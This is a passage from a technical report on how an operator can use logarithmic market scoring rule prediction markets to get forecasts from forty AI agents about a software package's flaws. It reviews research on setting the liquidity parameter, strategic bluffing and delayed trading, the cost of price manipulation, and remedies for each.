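The loss limit depends only on the starting quantities. If nobody owns the starting shares of a yes/no market, the limit is the starting b times ln 2, or $13.86 here, however deep the market becomes later. The operator can make money whatever the outcome, provided trading was heavy and the final price is not too close to 0 or 1.

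With this flexibility, the quotes no longer add up to $1. Othman and colleagues proved that no market maker can have all three properties: the cost of a trade is the same however a trader splits it up, prices always sum to 1, and prices move less as trading grows. They gave up the second, so the prices for n outcomes sum to between 1 and 1 + αn ln n. The excess over 1 works like a commission, and they suggest choosing α to match the 5% to 20% that bookmakers usually take. Agents cannot sell shares, since otherwise they could sell one of each outcome for more than $1. An agent that wants to get out of a yes position buys no-shares instead.

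The commission can make the forecast less precise. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers* (Li and Vaughan, 2013) proves that, within a broad class of market makers, none whose liquidity grows with trading can always let a trader move the price to its belief. Several beliefs can therefore be consistent with the same quotes. In the example with α = 0.05, yes-shares and no-shares each start at 53.5 cents, so an agent that puts the probability anywhere between 0.465 and 0.535 has no reason to trade. The operator learns only that the agent's belief lies in that range.

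The commission also reduces what agents earn from research. With α = 0.05, b must start at about $27.60 for the first $1 examination to pay, compared with $17.66 in a plain LMSR, which raises the loss cap from $12.24 to about $19. Starting with fewer shares lowers the cap but makes early prices jump on small orders, as Othman and colleagues acknowledge.

Othman and colleagues consider a simpler fix, a 3% fee with part of the proceeds going toward a higher b. But raising b this way pulls prices back toward equality and rewards agents for choosing how they split their orders. Othman and Sandholm (2012), in *Automated Market Makers That Enable New Settings*, later add a charge that shrinks as trading accumulates. With enough trading, the gap between buying and selling prices falls to zero while the loss stays bounded, whereas the 2010 design could only narrow that gap to a fixed positive amount.

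All of these designs help most when many traders disagree and keep trading. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that a subsidized market maker is worth its cost when trading partners are scarce, and that an ordinary order book can take over once enough traders arrive. An operator that keeps both should expect to keep paying the subsidy. In the model in *Who Aggregates Information?*, informed traders choose the LMSR because people posting offers on the order book set prices to protect themselves against better-informed traders. For an obscure question and forty agents, a plain LMSR with a carefully chosen b seems the better tool.

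### A live test against a market maker that learns

The LMSR sets its price from the number of shares sold, without inferring anything from what the trades reveal. Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail (2010), in *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making*, tested whether a program that makes such inferences could provide the same service for less money.

Their Bayesian market maker keeps an estimate of the contract's value and a measure of its uncertainty. When a trader asks to buy, the program quotes a price equal to what its estimate would be if the trader accepted. It then updates the estimate based on whether the trader accepts. As trades accumulate, its uncertainty falls and it narrows the gap between its buying and selling prices. If the uncertainty gets too low, the program responds slowly to news, so it also checks whether its most recent trades would have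 been more likely under twice the uncertainty. If so, it doubles the uncertainty.

Brahma and colleagues compared two market makers by having the same students trade in two markets at once, because groups of people differ and a single group learns from one session to the next. Each student watched a ball move randomly around a grid. One contract's value depended on how often the ball reached the right edge before the left, and the other's on how often it reached the bottom before the top. The two directions followed the same rules, so the contracts were equally hard to value. The LMSR ran one market, with b = 125, and the Bayesian program ran the other. The researchers chose 125 because it gave both programs about the same average gap between buying and selling prices in simulations.

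The six experiments had 9 to 17 students each. In the table, prices run from 0 to 100, and the error is the typical distance between the price and the true value late in trading.

| Experiment | Students | LMSR profit | Bayesian profit | LMSR error | Bayesian error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Constant value | 11 | −1,350 | 47,232 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 2. Value changes, everyone sees the same ball | 9 | −1,511 | 8,973 | 16.5 | 6.8 |
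| 3. Ball visible for only two minutes | 17 | −1,602 | 4,084 | 14.6 | 0.9 |
| 4. Constant value of 19 | 17 | −2,619 | −10,589 | 14.8 | 17.1 |
| 5. Constant value of 85 | 17 | −3,169 | 9,135 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| 6. Value changes, each student sees a different ball | 17 | −92 | 20,226 | 6.9 | 6.6 |

The Bayesian program made money in five of the six experiments, and its late prices were more accurate in the same five. Some of these results are weaker than they look. About 30,000 of its profit in the first experiment came from one student willing to buy at a price of 100. In the sixth, the students misunderstood the payoff and the price settled near 60, although the contract was worth 30, so the small errors reported for that run cannot measure the distance from the true value. The LMSR ran at only one setting, and Brahma and colleagues note that a larger b would have steadied its price but increased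 its losses.

The fourth experiment matters most to an operator with untrusted agents. The contract was worth 19 but started at a price of 50, so the students had to sell the shares they had been given to bring the price down. They sold slowly, and the Bayesian program inferred a higher value from their behavior and lost 10,589. The LMSR could not have lost more than 8,664 in any of the experiments. In 1,000 simulated markets where the value sometimes jumped to a random new level, the Bayesian program's worst loss was 50,184.

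These traders were students competing for gift certificates and course credit. None had studied the program to exploit it, and Brahma and colleagues say they do not know how well it would hold up against someone who had. An AI agent could test thousands of trading sequences against a copy of the program before placing its first order. Until someone shows that such a program can withstand this, its average savings do not justify giving up the loss cap.

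### Choosing b

Othman and colleagues write that setting b is "more art than science", and operators have often relied on simulations and guesswork. The results above allow a more systematic approach.

1. Estimate what research costs and how much it adds. The operator can run a similar agent itself to find the cost. For the information, it can use past questions: an honest agent's average trading profit per question, divided by b, estimates the nats it adds. This takes many questions because luck dominates any single result. For an examination that is right two times in three, about 130 questions are needed to bring the standard error down to half of the quantity being measured.
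2. Decide how confident the price should be able to get, and divide the cost of research by the information that one more examination would add just before that point. With $1 examinations and a target of 0.89, this gives $27.40.
3. Check the agents' cash. Moving the price from 0.50 to 0.89 at this b takes about $41, which the agents on the winning side need to have between them.
4. Check the loss cap, here $18.99, against the budget. If the budget is too small, the operator has to accept a less confident price or find a way to make the research cheaper.

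An opening price far from 0.50 changes the second step. If the market opens at 0.06, even the first $1 examination requires a b of $78.53, and the loss cap is $222.50. Evidence about an unlikely event is expensive because most examinations barely change the forecast.

Trading soon shows whether b was set badly. If b is too low, single orders move the price too much. A formula from Brahma and colleagues implies that if agents disagree and trade in blocks of 20 shares around 0.50, the price will keep swinging over a range of about 10 cents at b = $100, but 51 cents at b = $17.66. If the price never leaves its opening value, research may not pay, or the agents may just agree with the opening forecast. The operator can find out which by paying one agent directly to examine the package and checking whether the result would have moved the price.

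If b is too high, large orders barely move the price. Trades keep coming in the same direction, and agents spend their whole balance without moving the price to the probability they report when asked. The operator may also pay several times what the research costs. In either case, it should correct b in the next market, not the current one, because changing b during trading can give free money to whoever holds shares.

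## Whether agents that trade repeatedly report honestly

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty because an agent cannot change the forecast it replaces. This is always true of an agent's first trade, but the forecast it replaces in a later trade may depend on its first, because other agents have seen that trade and reacted to it. The agent might therefore earn more by withholding its information at first, or by bluffing, which means trading against its own information to mislead others and then profiting from their mistakes.

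Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, worked out when forward-looking traders report honestly in an LMSR market. Their analysis centers on a three-move game in which Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Both are risk-neutral, and each has one private piece of information, called a signal. Both know the order of play and how the signals relate to the outcome.

Bob trades only once, so he does best by reporting honestly. The same is true of Alice on her last trade, so the only open question is whether her first trade is honest. If Bob's trade reveals his signal, Alice's last trade sets the price that both signals together imply, whatever she did first. Her first trade then doesn't change their combined profit on average, so she does best with the one that leaves Bob the least profit.

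### When the signals overlap

Suppose Alice and Bob each examine the whole software package. Each examination is right two times in three, and the errors are independent. The market opens at 0.50 with b = $100, and together they earn $10.71 on average. If Alice's examination gives a yes, her average profits are as follows, rounded to the cent.

| Alice's first move | First trade | Last trade | Total |
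|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: raise the price to 0.67 | $5.66 | $0 | $5.66 |
| Wait: leave it at 0.50 | $0 | $5.04 | $5.04 |
| Bluff: lower it to 0.33 | −$17.44 | $20.63 | $3.18 |

Bob believes the bluff and leaves the price too low, but Alice earns less from it than she would by reporting honestly or waiting.

Chen and colleagues explain the result with a formula for Bob's average profit:

b × [H(Bob's signal given Alice's move) − H(Bob's signal given the outcome)],

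where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Alice cannot affect the second term. She makes the first term as small as possible by revealing everything she knows, because her signal helps to predict his. If she reveals a yes, the chance that Bob also has a yes rises from 1/2 to 5/9, so his signal adds less to the price.

They proved that when signals are independent given the outcome, it is an equilibrium for every trader to report honestly at the first opportunity, meaning that no trader can gain by changing only their own strategy. This is the only equilibrium if every signal is informative and different signals lead to different beliefs. The result holds for any finite number of traders and trades.

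### When neither signal is worth anything alone

Suppose the package has a client and a server, and someone will report a critical flaw if and only if the two use different versions of a protocol. Alice has checked the client, and Bob has checked the server. Each component uses the new version with probability 0.51, independently of the other.

Alice learns almost nothing from her check alone, because the chance of a mismatch is 0.49 if the client uses the new version and 0.51 if it uses the old one. If she trades honestly, she earns 2 cents on average. Bob can then infer what she saw from the direction of her trade, so he knows the answer and earns $69.29. If Alice instead waits for Bob to trade first, he earns the 2 cents and she earns the $69.29.

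Alice could make even more from a trusting opponent. Moving the price to the wrong side of 0.50 costs her about 6 cents on average. If Bob believes her and pushes the price of the wrong answer to 0.99, she earns $459.51 by moving the right answer from 0.01 to 0.99. The operator still loses only $68.31. Nearly all the rest of Alice's profit comes from Bob, who loses about $390. Conitzer describes a bluff of this kind in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*.

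A rational Bob would allow for the chance that Alice is bluffing. Chen and colleagues give an example in which Alice and Bob each see a coin toss and the market asks whether both coins came up heads. On her first move, Alice can only trade honestly or act as if she had heads. If the coins are fair, then in equilibrium she bluffs one time in three when she has tails. So if Bob has heads and Alice has moved the price to 0.50, he raises it only to 0.75.

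At b = $100, if Alice has tails, she can earn $28.77 by immediately moving the price from its opening value of 0.25 to almost 0. If she bluffs, she first loses $40.55 and then has an even chance of winning $138.63, so her average profit is also $28.77. She would average $34.66 by waiting until Bob has traded, as long as he infers nothing from her silence, but the rules of the example don't allow her to wait.

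The signals in the protocol and coin examples are independent, whereas two examinations of the same package tend to agree because both reflect the same outcome. Chen and colleagues proved that with independent signals, honest trading is not an equilibrium if anyone trades more than once. The proof assumes that each trader's signal affects the forecast whatever the others have seen.

### Substitutes and complements

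Chen and Waggoner's *Informational Substitutes* (2017) develops a theory that covers both kinds of case. Signals are substitutes if each is worth less to a trader who already knows more, and complements if each is worth more. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, while temperature and dew point are complements because rain is likely when the two are close together.

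Traders can reveal their information a little at a time, so the strongest version of these definitions requires a signal's value to fall (for substitutes) or rise (for complements) even when the trader learns only part of another signal. Chen and Waggoner proved that, under this version, traders rush to reveal strict substitutes in every equilibrium and delay revealing strict complements as long as possible. The converses also hold. For example, if signals are not substitutes, then for some order of trading no equilibrium reveals everything immediately.

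A simple check is to add up what two signals are worth separately and divide by what they are worth together. A ratio below 1 means the signals are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. The ratio is 1.06 for the two examinations of the whole package and 0.0006 for the protocol versions.

Complements also arise when agents divide the work. Suppose the package has two modules, each with a 29.3% chance of containing a critical flaw, so the chance of at least one flaw is 0.50. Alice inspects one module and Bob the other. Their inspections catch every flaw, and someone will report any flaw within the 90 days. At b = $100, the first trader earns $26.55 on average, and the second earns $42.76.

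Alice earns more by waiting even if she has found a flaw and so already knows the answer. She earns up to $69.31 by trading at once. If she lets Bob trade first, there is a 71% chance that he finds nothing and lowers the price to 0.29 before she buys, and her average profit is $86.83. An operator that tells agents to divide up the code may therefore get better coverage but slower reporting.

*The Structure of Signals* (Wellman, Hong and Page, 2012) helps an operator tell which case they face. The result on early honesty requires signals that are independent given the outcome, which is often true of noisy measurements of the same outcome but almost never true of signals that come from looking at different attributes of something.

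Copies of one model have a strong incentive to act quickly, because an examination that mostly repeats an earlier one earns very little. With forty copies, duplicated research is a bigger problem than delay.

Many sets of signals are neither substitutes nor complements, and a trader may then reveal only part of what it knows. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives efficient ways to compute such strategies in some versions of the three-move game, for example when Alice has only a few possible signals and the scoring rule meets a smoothness condition. It does not solve the general case.

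### Whether the price is right in the end

Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, asked whether the price eventually reflects everything the traders collectively know, however they behave along the way. In his market-scoring-rule model, a fixed number of risk-neutral traders take turns trading, infinitely many times, before the market closes. Their combined information determines what the contract is worth.

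The answer depends on whether the contract is separable. A contract is non-separable if, for some starting probabilities, every trader would value it at the same price v whatever that trader had seen, even though its true value might differ from v. Otherwise, it is separable.

The protocol contract is non-separable. Suppose each component is equally likely to use either version, giving four equally likely combinations, two of which are mismatches. Alice's check rules out two combinations and leaves one match and one mismatch, so she values the contract at 50 cents whatever she sees. Bob does too. Neither has a reason to trade, and the price can stay at 50 cents forever even though together they know the answer.

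Ostrovsky proved that the price of a separable contract converges to its true value in every equilibrium, for any starting probabilities and any strictly proper scoring rule. The price of a non-separable contract fails to converge to its true value in some equilibrium for some starting probabilities.

The proof considers an outsider who sees every trade and knows the traders' strategies but has no private information. A standard theorem about sequences of rational beliefs implies that the outsider's beliefs must eventually settle. Suppose they settle while the contract's value is still in doubt. Separability then implies that some trader could make at least some fixed average profit by moving the price in any sufficiently late round. A trader who never takes such a profit is not maximizing, so the outsider's beliefs cannot settle this way in equilibrium.

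Contracts that pay in exactly one combination of signals, such as the one on two heads, are separable. So is the two-module contract, which pays in every combination but one, and so is a contract that pays if at least a given number of agents have a positive result.

An operator may not be able to tell whether its contract qualifies because, as Galanis and Mikhalishchev point out, the test requires knowing exactly what information each trader has. The theorem also assumes that traders hold precise probabilities. *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis, 2019) showed that separable contracts can fail if some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike that imprecision, and that the operator's opening price can then affect how much information the market aggregates. The paper's experiment with prediction markets confirmed both effects. Galanis has since tested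 separable contracts with AI traders.

Even where the theorem applies, individual trades may be dishonest. For example, the two-heads contract is separable, but Alice still bluffs in the restricted game. Chen and colleagues proved that when signals are independent, every signal matters, and trading can go on forever, no equilibrium reveals all the information within any finite number of trades. An operator therefore can't assume that the price on day 30 includes everything the agents knew on day 1.

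### What a deadline does

Gao, Zhang and Chen, in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, found every equilibrium of the LMSR game in which traders have independent signals and trade in a finite, known sequence. If Alice's last turn comes after Bob's, she reveals nothing until he has had his last turn. The paper describes this as a race to delay. The result requires that the other traders can always work out a trader's signal from an honest trade.

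If the forty agents hold independent pieces of the answer and trading closes at midnight on day 90, the price may carry little information for most of the 90 days. The good forecast would then arrive near the close, when it is least useful to the operator, and some agents might miss the deadline.

The operator can close trading before the question resolves. If it needs the forecast on day 10, it can stop trading then and settle the shares on day 90. The final rush of trades then comes earlier, but the forecast leaves out anything agents learn after trading closes. The operator could run a second market to collect that later information, but it would have to pay a second subsidy.

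### A laboratory test

Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, tested these predictions with human traders in market-scoring-rule markets. The traders' signals were independent given the outcome in some markets and unconditionally independent in others. Some markets had a fixed trading order that all the traders knew, while others left the order open. The experiment also compared reporting a probability directly with buying and selling shares.

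Markets with a fixed order aggregated information more accurately than open ones. In the fixed-order markets, complementary information took longer to reach the price, and traders delayed more, as the theory predicts. Jian and Sami found no sign that complementary information led to more bluffing. That fits Gao and colleagues' later analysis, in which traders with independent signals wait for the others to finish.

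Traders in the open markets did not behave as the theory predicts. Most real markets are open, so the theory is not a reliable guide to how an operator's agents will behave. It made no significant difference whether traders reported probabilities or bought shares, so an operator can choose whichever its agents handle more easily.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to let each agent trade only once. An agent that cannot trade again gains nothing by misleading others, so it does best to report its true belief whatever they do. But an agent that can choose when to trade may still wait. Chen and colleagues showed that a trader with an independent signal prefers to go second. The limit also prevents an agent from correcting its forecast if it later learns something new.

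A set order prevents agents from choosing when to trade, and the laboratory results favor it, but it does not make early trades more profitable. In the two-module example, the first agent earns $26.55 on average, so it would not pay for a $30 inspection, although the second agent would. In the protocol example, no agent would pay even 3 cents to go first.

Both rules require knowing which accounts belong to the same owner. An owner with two accounts can trade twice under a one-trade rule. If the trading order is fixed and the owner's accounts come first and last, the owner is in Alice's position.

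Conitzer proposes asking agents for their evidence instead of a probability. A program combines the reports and pays each agent for what its report adds. In the protocol example, Alice would report which version she saw, so the program would determine the answer even if the versions were equally likely. The program could average the payments over all possible reporting orders, so that neither agent loses by going first. Conitzer thought the idea probably impractical, because it was hard to imagine a program that could turn arbitrary statements into probabilities. Language models can now attempt this, but the operator would have to trust the model's judgment, and untrusted agents would have a reason to learn how to influence the model.

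The operator could also pay enough to make honesty each agent's best strategy whatever the others do. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, identify three conditions that ordinary scoring-rule markets need for honest reporting. Agents must report in a set order, each must have only one chance to influence the others, and none can expect to lose by taking the others' beliefs into account. Their alternative markets keep honesty the best strategy without these conditions, but the operator's worst-case loss is higher, by an amount they prove is the smallest possible.

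Discounting reduces the reward for waiting without requiring the operator to identify anyone. Chen and colleagues propose a version in which the market multiplies the profit or loss on each trade by a factor that shrinks as trading proceeds. They proved that, for two traders with independent signals, this makes the gap between the price and the fully informed forecast shrink exponentially with the number of trades. The loss cap stays at $69.31 in the running example. An open market should base the discount on elapsed time, because an agent could reduce everyone else's pay by making many tiny trades if the discount depended on the number of trades.

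The required discount depends on how complementary the signals are. In the two-module example, the market would have to cut the profit on Alice's second trade by about 38% for trading first to pay her as much on average as waiting. In the protocol example, the cut would have to be more than 99.9%. Discounting also underpays agents for evidence that first appears late, and it reduces the late losses of an agent that wants to distort the price.

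Closing the market at a random time has a similar effect. A risk-neutral trader treats a 38% chance that the market closes before her next trade as a 38% cut in that trade's profit. Ostrovsky notes that his convergence result for a related model, in which dealers set the prices, also covers markets that may end after any round.

Random closing deters long waits better than short ones. If the software market has a 1% chance of closing each day, an agent that waits an hour for a rival to trade faces only about a 0.04% risk that the market closes in that hour. But the market has a 60% chance of closing before day 90, and if it does, its final price won't reflect any later evidence. Like discounting, random closing doesn't require knowing who owns which account.

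Chen and Waggoner found that no useful scoring rule turns certain sets of signals into substitutes, so changing the rule does not always work. Changing the question may work better. In the two-module example, the operator could open a separate market on each module, so that each agent knows the full answer to one question and gains nothing by waiting for the other agent to trade. With b at $57.31 and opening prices of 0.293, the two markets together cost $69.31 on average, the same as the single market, and each agent earns $34.66. However, the most the operator can lose is higher, at $140.75 across both markets, and the operator has to know in advance how to divide the question.

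## Working out what an attack on the forecast costs

An agent that waits or bluffs is still trying to make money in the market, but a manipulator is not. Suppose the operator will stop using the software package if the forecast is above 0.50 at decision time, which would lose the package's seller a $1 million contract. Honest agents have done their research, and the price is an accurate 0.80. The seller controls one of the forty agents and wants the price below 0.50.

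### The cost of a single push

Moving the price from p to q earns the attacker b ln(q/p) if the answer is yes and b ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is no. If p is accurate, a yes has probability p, and the attacker's expected loss is

b × KL(p‖q) = b [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

*Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2011) uses the same expression for the cost of a false report. At b = $100, the company's agent pays $47.00 for 138.63 no-shares, lowering the price to 0.50. It has a 20% chance of gaining $91.63 and an 80% chance of losing the $47.00, so its expected loss is $19.27.

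| Push from 0.80 to | Cash needed at b = $100 | Expected loss at b = $100 | b at which the expected loss is $1 million | Loss cap at that b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | $13.35 | $2.57 | $38.9 million | $26.9 million |
| 0.50 | $47.00 | $19.27 | $5.2 million | $3.6 million |
| 0.20 | $138.63 | $83.18 | $1.2 million | $0.8 million |

The subsidy by itself deters only attackers with small stakes. For the cost of the push alone to deter the company, the operator would need a b of about $5.2 million and would have to risk about $3.6 million on a question about one package.

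Small pushes are especially cheap because the cost grows roughly with the square of the distance the price moves. Moving the price one cent from 0.80 costs the attacker about 3 cents. If the accurate price were 0.52, lowering it to the operator's threshold of 0.50 would cost 8 cents. If an attacker's gain outside the market rises steadily with the forecast's error, some push is always profitable. For example, an agent that earns $1 for every cent it lowers the forecast would profit most by lowering the price from 0.80 to about 0.55, gaining $24.72 outside the market and losing $13.48 in it.

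Using a different market maker changes these figures but not the conclusion. With the same $69.31 cap, pushing the forecast from 0.80 to 0.50 costs $24.95 in the quadratic market and $13.86 in the constant-product market.

An attacker will look for the cheapest method, so *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (2026) defines the cost of manipulation as the smallest loss with which any attack can move the reported price by a given factor. In a single LMSR, splitting the order saves nothing because of path independence. The definition also covers forecasts that combine prices from several market makers, where the cost depends on how the prices are combined. If the operator splits b = $100 into five markets with b = $20 each and uses their median price, the attacker has to move only three of them, which costs $11.56. Using the mean brings the cost back to $19.27.

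### Why an attack can attract research

Anyone who corrects the price can earn what the attacker loses. An agent that still believes the probability is 0.80 expects to earn $19.27 by moving the price from 0.50 back to 0.80, and the company then has to pay again.

Hanson and the economist Ryan Oprea went further and argued that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. They made the argument in *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), later published as *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009). Their model adapts one by Albert Kyle, in which informed traders place orders alongside noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the contract's value. The price depends on the total of all orders, so noise trading helps informed traders hide what they know.

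In the simplest version of Kyle's model, a single informed trader removes half of the uncertainty about the value, measured as variance, however much noise there is. With more noise, the trader places larger orders, and its profit grows in proportion to the noise. Suppose this profit just covers the cost of its research. If the noise becomes about 2.1 times as large, a second informed trader can also cover that cost, and the share of uncertainty that remains falls from a half to a third.

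Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator that loses utility in proportion to the squared distance between the actual price and its target price. The other traders are risk-neutral, uncertain about the target, and able to put effort into research. The average target has no effect on prices because these traders anticipate and allow for it. The unpredictable part of the target acts as noise. When this part is more variable, the return on research rises, so traders do more research and prices become more accurate on average.

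A manipulator's trade can still move the price. In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson explains that buying does raise the price if everyone else's actions are held fixed. Accuracy improves not from the trade itself but from everyone knowing in advance that a manipulator may be present, and he concedes that the theory is no absolute guarantee.

*Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Huang and Shoham, 2014) points out that the result does not carry over to market scoring rules. In an LMSR, agents see each trade separately, so noise hides much less, and b stays the same however much noise there is. If the agents are certain a push is fake, the fastest one reverses it and nobody does new research.

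Doubt about the price can still make research profitable. Suppose a market with b = $20 has stopped at 0.80 because another examination costs $1 and would add only 73 cents to an agent's expected trading profit. Someone then pushes the price to 0.50. The other agents think the trade is equally likely to reflect real evidence, in which case 0.50 is right, or to be an attack, in which case 0.80 is right, so they now estimate the probability at 0.65. At that estimate, an examination would add $1.03, which is more than it costs. But the extra research may only repair the damage, so the forecast won't necessarily end up better than it was before the attack.

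### When nobody corrects the price

The correction depends first on the other traders expecting manipulation. Huang and Shoham study a manipulator that trades before an honest trader and cares only about the final price. If the honest trader knows about the manipulator, it ignores the manipulator's trade. If the honest trader doesn't know that a manipulator exists, the manipulator imitates a trader with the most extreme evidence possible and is believed. If the honest trader is unsure, the manipulator chooses at random among several of the most extreme reports, because always making the same one would give it away.

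The other traders also need a way to find out the truth. If only the company has seen the package's source code, the other agents can't tell a manipulative trade from one that reveals real information. Forty copies of one model may have the same trouble because they share errors. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) models what happens to the price after a manipulative trade when risk-averse traders may learn from the price. In the model, later trades undo only part of the manipulation, and the price recovers more slowly as it nears its old level. The model predicts that markets are harder to manipulate when they have more traders and when traders can learn less from the price. The LMSR also slows the end of a correction by paying little for it. At b = $100, correcting a price from 0.50 to 0.80 earns $19.27 on average, but correcting it from 0.75 to 0.80 earns only 70 cents, which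 may not cover the cost of running the agent.

If a manipulator pushes the price just before the market closes, honest agents have no time to correct it. Huang and Shoham note that a manipulator who trades last can move the price as far as it likes, even if everyone knows what it is doing. The company in the example would wait until the last second and pay $19.27 once. Closing at a random time makes this harder, as does using the median price over a period. If the operator takes the median over ten days and honest agents restore the price within an hour of each push, the company has to push about 120 times to keep the price down for more than five days, at an expected loss of $2,313.

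That calculation assumes that the honest agents can afford 120 corrections. Each correction takes $91.63 in cash, almost twice the $47.00 the attacker needs for each push, and the money is tied up in shares until the question resolves. If the forty agents have $100 each to spend, they can fully restore the price only 43 times. The attacker can exhaust their funds with about $2,100 in cash and an expected loss of about $870. Raising b doesn't help, because it increases the cost of pushes and corrections in the same proportion, so the honest agents can afford fewer corrections.

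Capital also matters when traders deal only with each other. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market with 100 well-informed traders and one large trader who always overvalued the contract by about 10 cents. The large trader needed around 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error. Smart and colleagues also derived a formula for the price at which such a market settles:

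price error = attacker's share of the capital × attacker's valuation error.

By this formula, the trader with 40% of the capital shifts the price by only 4 cents, so the 40% figure reflects its mild bias. An attacker with 37.5% of the capital that trades as if a flaw were impossible could hold the software forecast at 0.50 instead of 0.80. The formula leaves out the attacker's losses, which shrink its share as contracts settle. In the simulations, well-informed traders profited from the large trader's presence. Moderate herding, in which traders move their own estimates toward the market price, hardly affected the recovery. When traders copied the price completely, the recovery slowed and the price swung back and forth.

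Even if all the assumptions hold, Hanson and Oprea's result is about average accuracy. An operator with a threshold cares most about errors that put the price on the wrong side of it, and an attacker can wait until the price is close enough to the threshold to make the attack cheap.

### When others know about the outside stake

Chen, Gao and colleagues worked out how much of traders' information the market still reveals when one trader's outside stake is common knowledge. In their model, Alice trades once in an LMSR market, then Bob trades once. Alice also receives an outside payment that rises with the final price.

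Suppose Alice sells security audits and earns $1 outside the market for every cent on the final price. She and Bob have each examined the package, each result is right two times in three, and the market opens at 0.50 with b = $100. If Bob believes Alice got a yes, the final price is on average 30 cents higher than if he believes she got a no, so his belief is worth $30 to her. After a no, she could pretend to have a yes by moving the price to 0.67 instead of 0.33, which would cost her $23.10. Bob therefore cannot conclude from a price of 0.67 that Alice got a yes.

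Alice can still convince Bob by moving the price further, to 0.71, after a yes. This costs her only 41 cents compared with stopping at 0.67, because she believes a flaw is likely. After a no, the same trade would cost her $30, which cancels the benefit of deceiving him. Bob can therefore infer her result from her trade, so the final price reflects both examinations.

Chen, Gao and colleagues proved that an equilibrium of this kind exists exactly when Alice would be willing to push the price at least as far to prove a true yes as to fake one. This condition always holds if the two signals are independent. When it fails, no equilibrium reveals everything. They describe an equilibrium for that case in which Alice sometimes fakes a yes and Bob discounts what he sees.

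The problem is worse if Bob knows only that Alice might have a stake. If she has no stake, she trades honestly and moves the price to 0.67 after seeing a yes. If she has a stake and sees a no, she can fake a yes by making the same trade, which costs her $23.10 and gains her up to $30. Whenever faking gains her more than it costs, no equilibrium lets Bob tell these two cases apart, so the market loses information even if Alice is honest. In this example, raising b above about $130 would make faking unprofitable. With a $1 million stake, the operator would again need a b in the millions.

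Both results depend on Bob trading last. They suggest that an operator should require agents to disclose their outside interests, though an untrusted agent has little reason to disclose them truthfully.

The outside stake may be a position in another market. Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami analyzed this case in 2010, and the lecture slides *Composition of Markets with Conflicting Incentives* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Moller, 2010) explain it with an example. Alice trades in one market, then Bob trades in a second, followed by Alice. Alice's information is enough to answer the first market's question but is only half of what is needed to answer the second, and Bob has the other half. If Alice reports honestly in the first market, Bob learns what she knows and takes all the profit in the second.

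Suppose b is $100 in the first market and $1,000 in the second. Alice would earn $69.31 by reporting honestly in the first market. If she leaves the price there unchanged and Bob learns nothing from her silence, she earns $693.15 in the second. The second market's final price still reflects all the information, but the first market's may not. An operator whose question overlaps with a much larger market may therefore get a poor forecast even if no one pushes the price the wrong way.

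### Limiting how far one trade can move the price

Huang and Shoham propose a limit on how far a trader can move the price in one turn. Honest traders who take turns in a fixed order and think only about the current trade each move the price as far toward their belief as the limit allows. A trader who stops short of the limit reveals exactly what it believes. Huang and Shoham proved that without a manipulator, the price still comes to reflect all the traders' information if the limit is large enough, though this takes more rounds.

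A manipulator that pretends to have extreme evidence has to keep pushing the price longer than the other traders, so it will usually be the last to stop short of the limit. Huang and Shoham's rule uses the price at the moment all traders but one have revealed their beliefs.

The simulated markets had two to four traders, one of them a manipulator that the others did not suspect. Each trader had one of 100 possible signals, and the limits ranged from 1 to 50 cents. With two traders, the early price was closer on average than the final price to what the honest trader's information implied, whatever the limit, and at best its error was about a tenth as large. With a small enough limit, the manipulator was the last to reveal its signal more than 80% of the time in most settings, compared with 50% without limits. When it was not the last, stopping early did almost no harm. Markets with the best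 limits often needed fewer than ten rounds.

The rule worked worst when honest traders also tended to have extreme signals, because the manipulator did not stand out. Smaller limits did not always help. Under a very tight limit, an honest trader may have to use its full turn whatever it knows, so its trade reveals nothing, while the manipulator keeps pushing the forecast.

With a limit of 5 cents, a single account that waits until the last second can move the software price only from 0.80 to 0.75. But if accounts are free, the company can use six in a row to reach 0.50, still at a total cost of $19.27. Extra accounts also defeat the stopping rule. Two fake traders with extreme signals can both keep pushing the price after every honest trader has revealed its belief, and the rule then waits for one of them. A trade limit is useful only if the operator can make extra accounts expensive or tie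 each one to a separate owner.

### Estimating the largest stake a market can withstand

An operator can estimate the largest outside stake that a market can withstand before opening it.

1. Find the price at which the decision would change, and call it q. Then choose an accurate price p at which a wrong decision would do serious harm. A push from 0.52 to 0.50 is almost free but may hardly matter, whereas one from 0.80 to 0.50 could be expensive for the operator.
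2. Calculate b × KL(p‖q), which is $19.27 in the example. If agents know exactly when the operator will use the price, this is the answer, since one push at the last moment is enough.
3. If the operator uses a median over time, estimate how many pushes the attacker would need. The operator can measure how quickly agents respond by pushing the price in a trial market itself. It expects to pay $19.27 to whoever corrects a push from 0.80 to 0.50. With 120 pushes, the attacker's expected loss is $2,313.
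4. Check how long the honest agents' money would last. For a push from 0.80 to 0.50, the attacker loses about 21 cents for each dollar that honest agents spend on corrections, whatever b is. With $4,000 between them, exhausting them costs about $870. Count only agents that could recognize the push as wrong, and use the lower of this figure and the one from step 3.
5. Compare the result with the largest stake that any possible trader has in the decision, multiplied by the chance that a successful push would change it.

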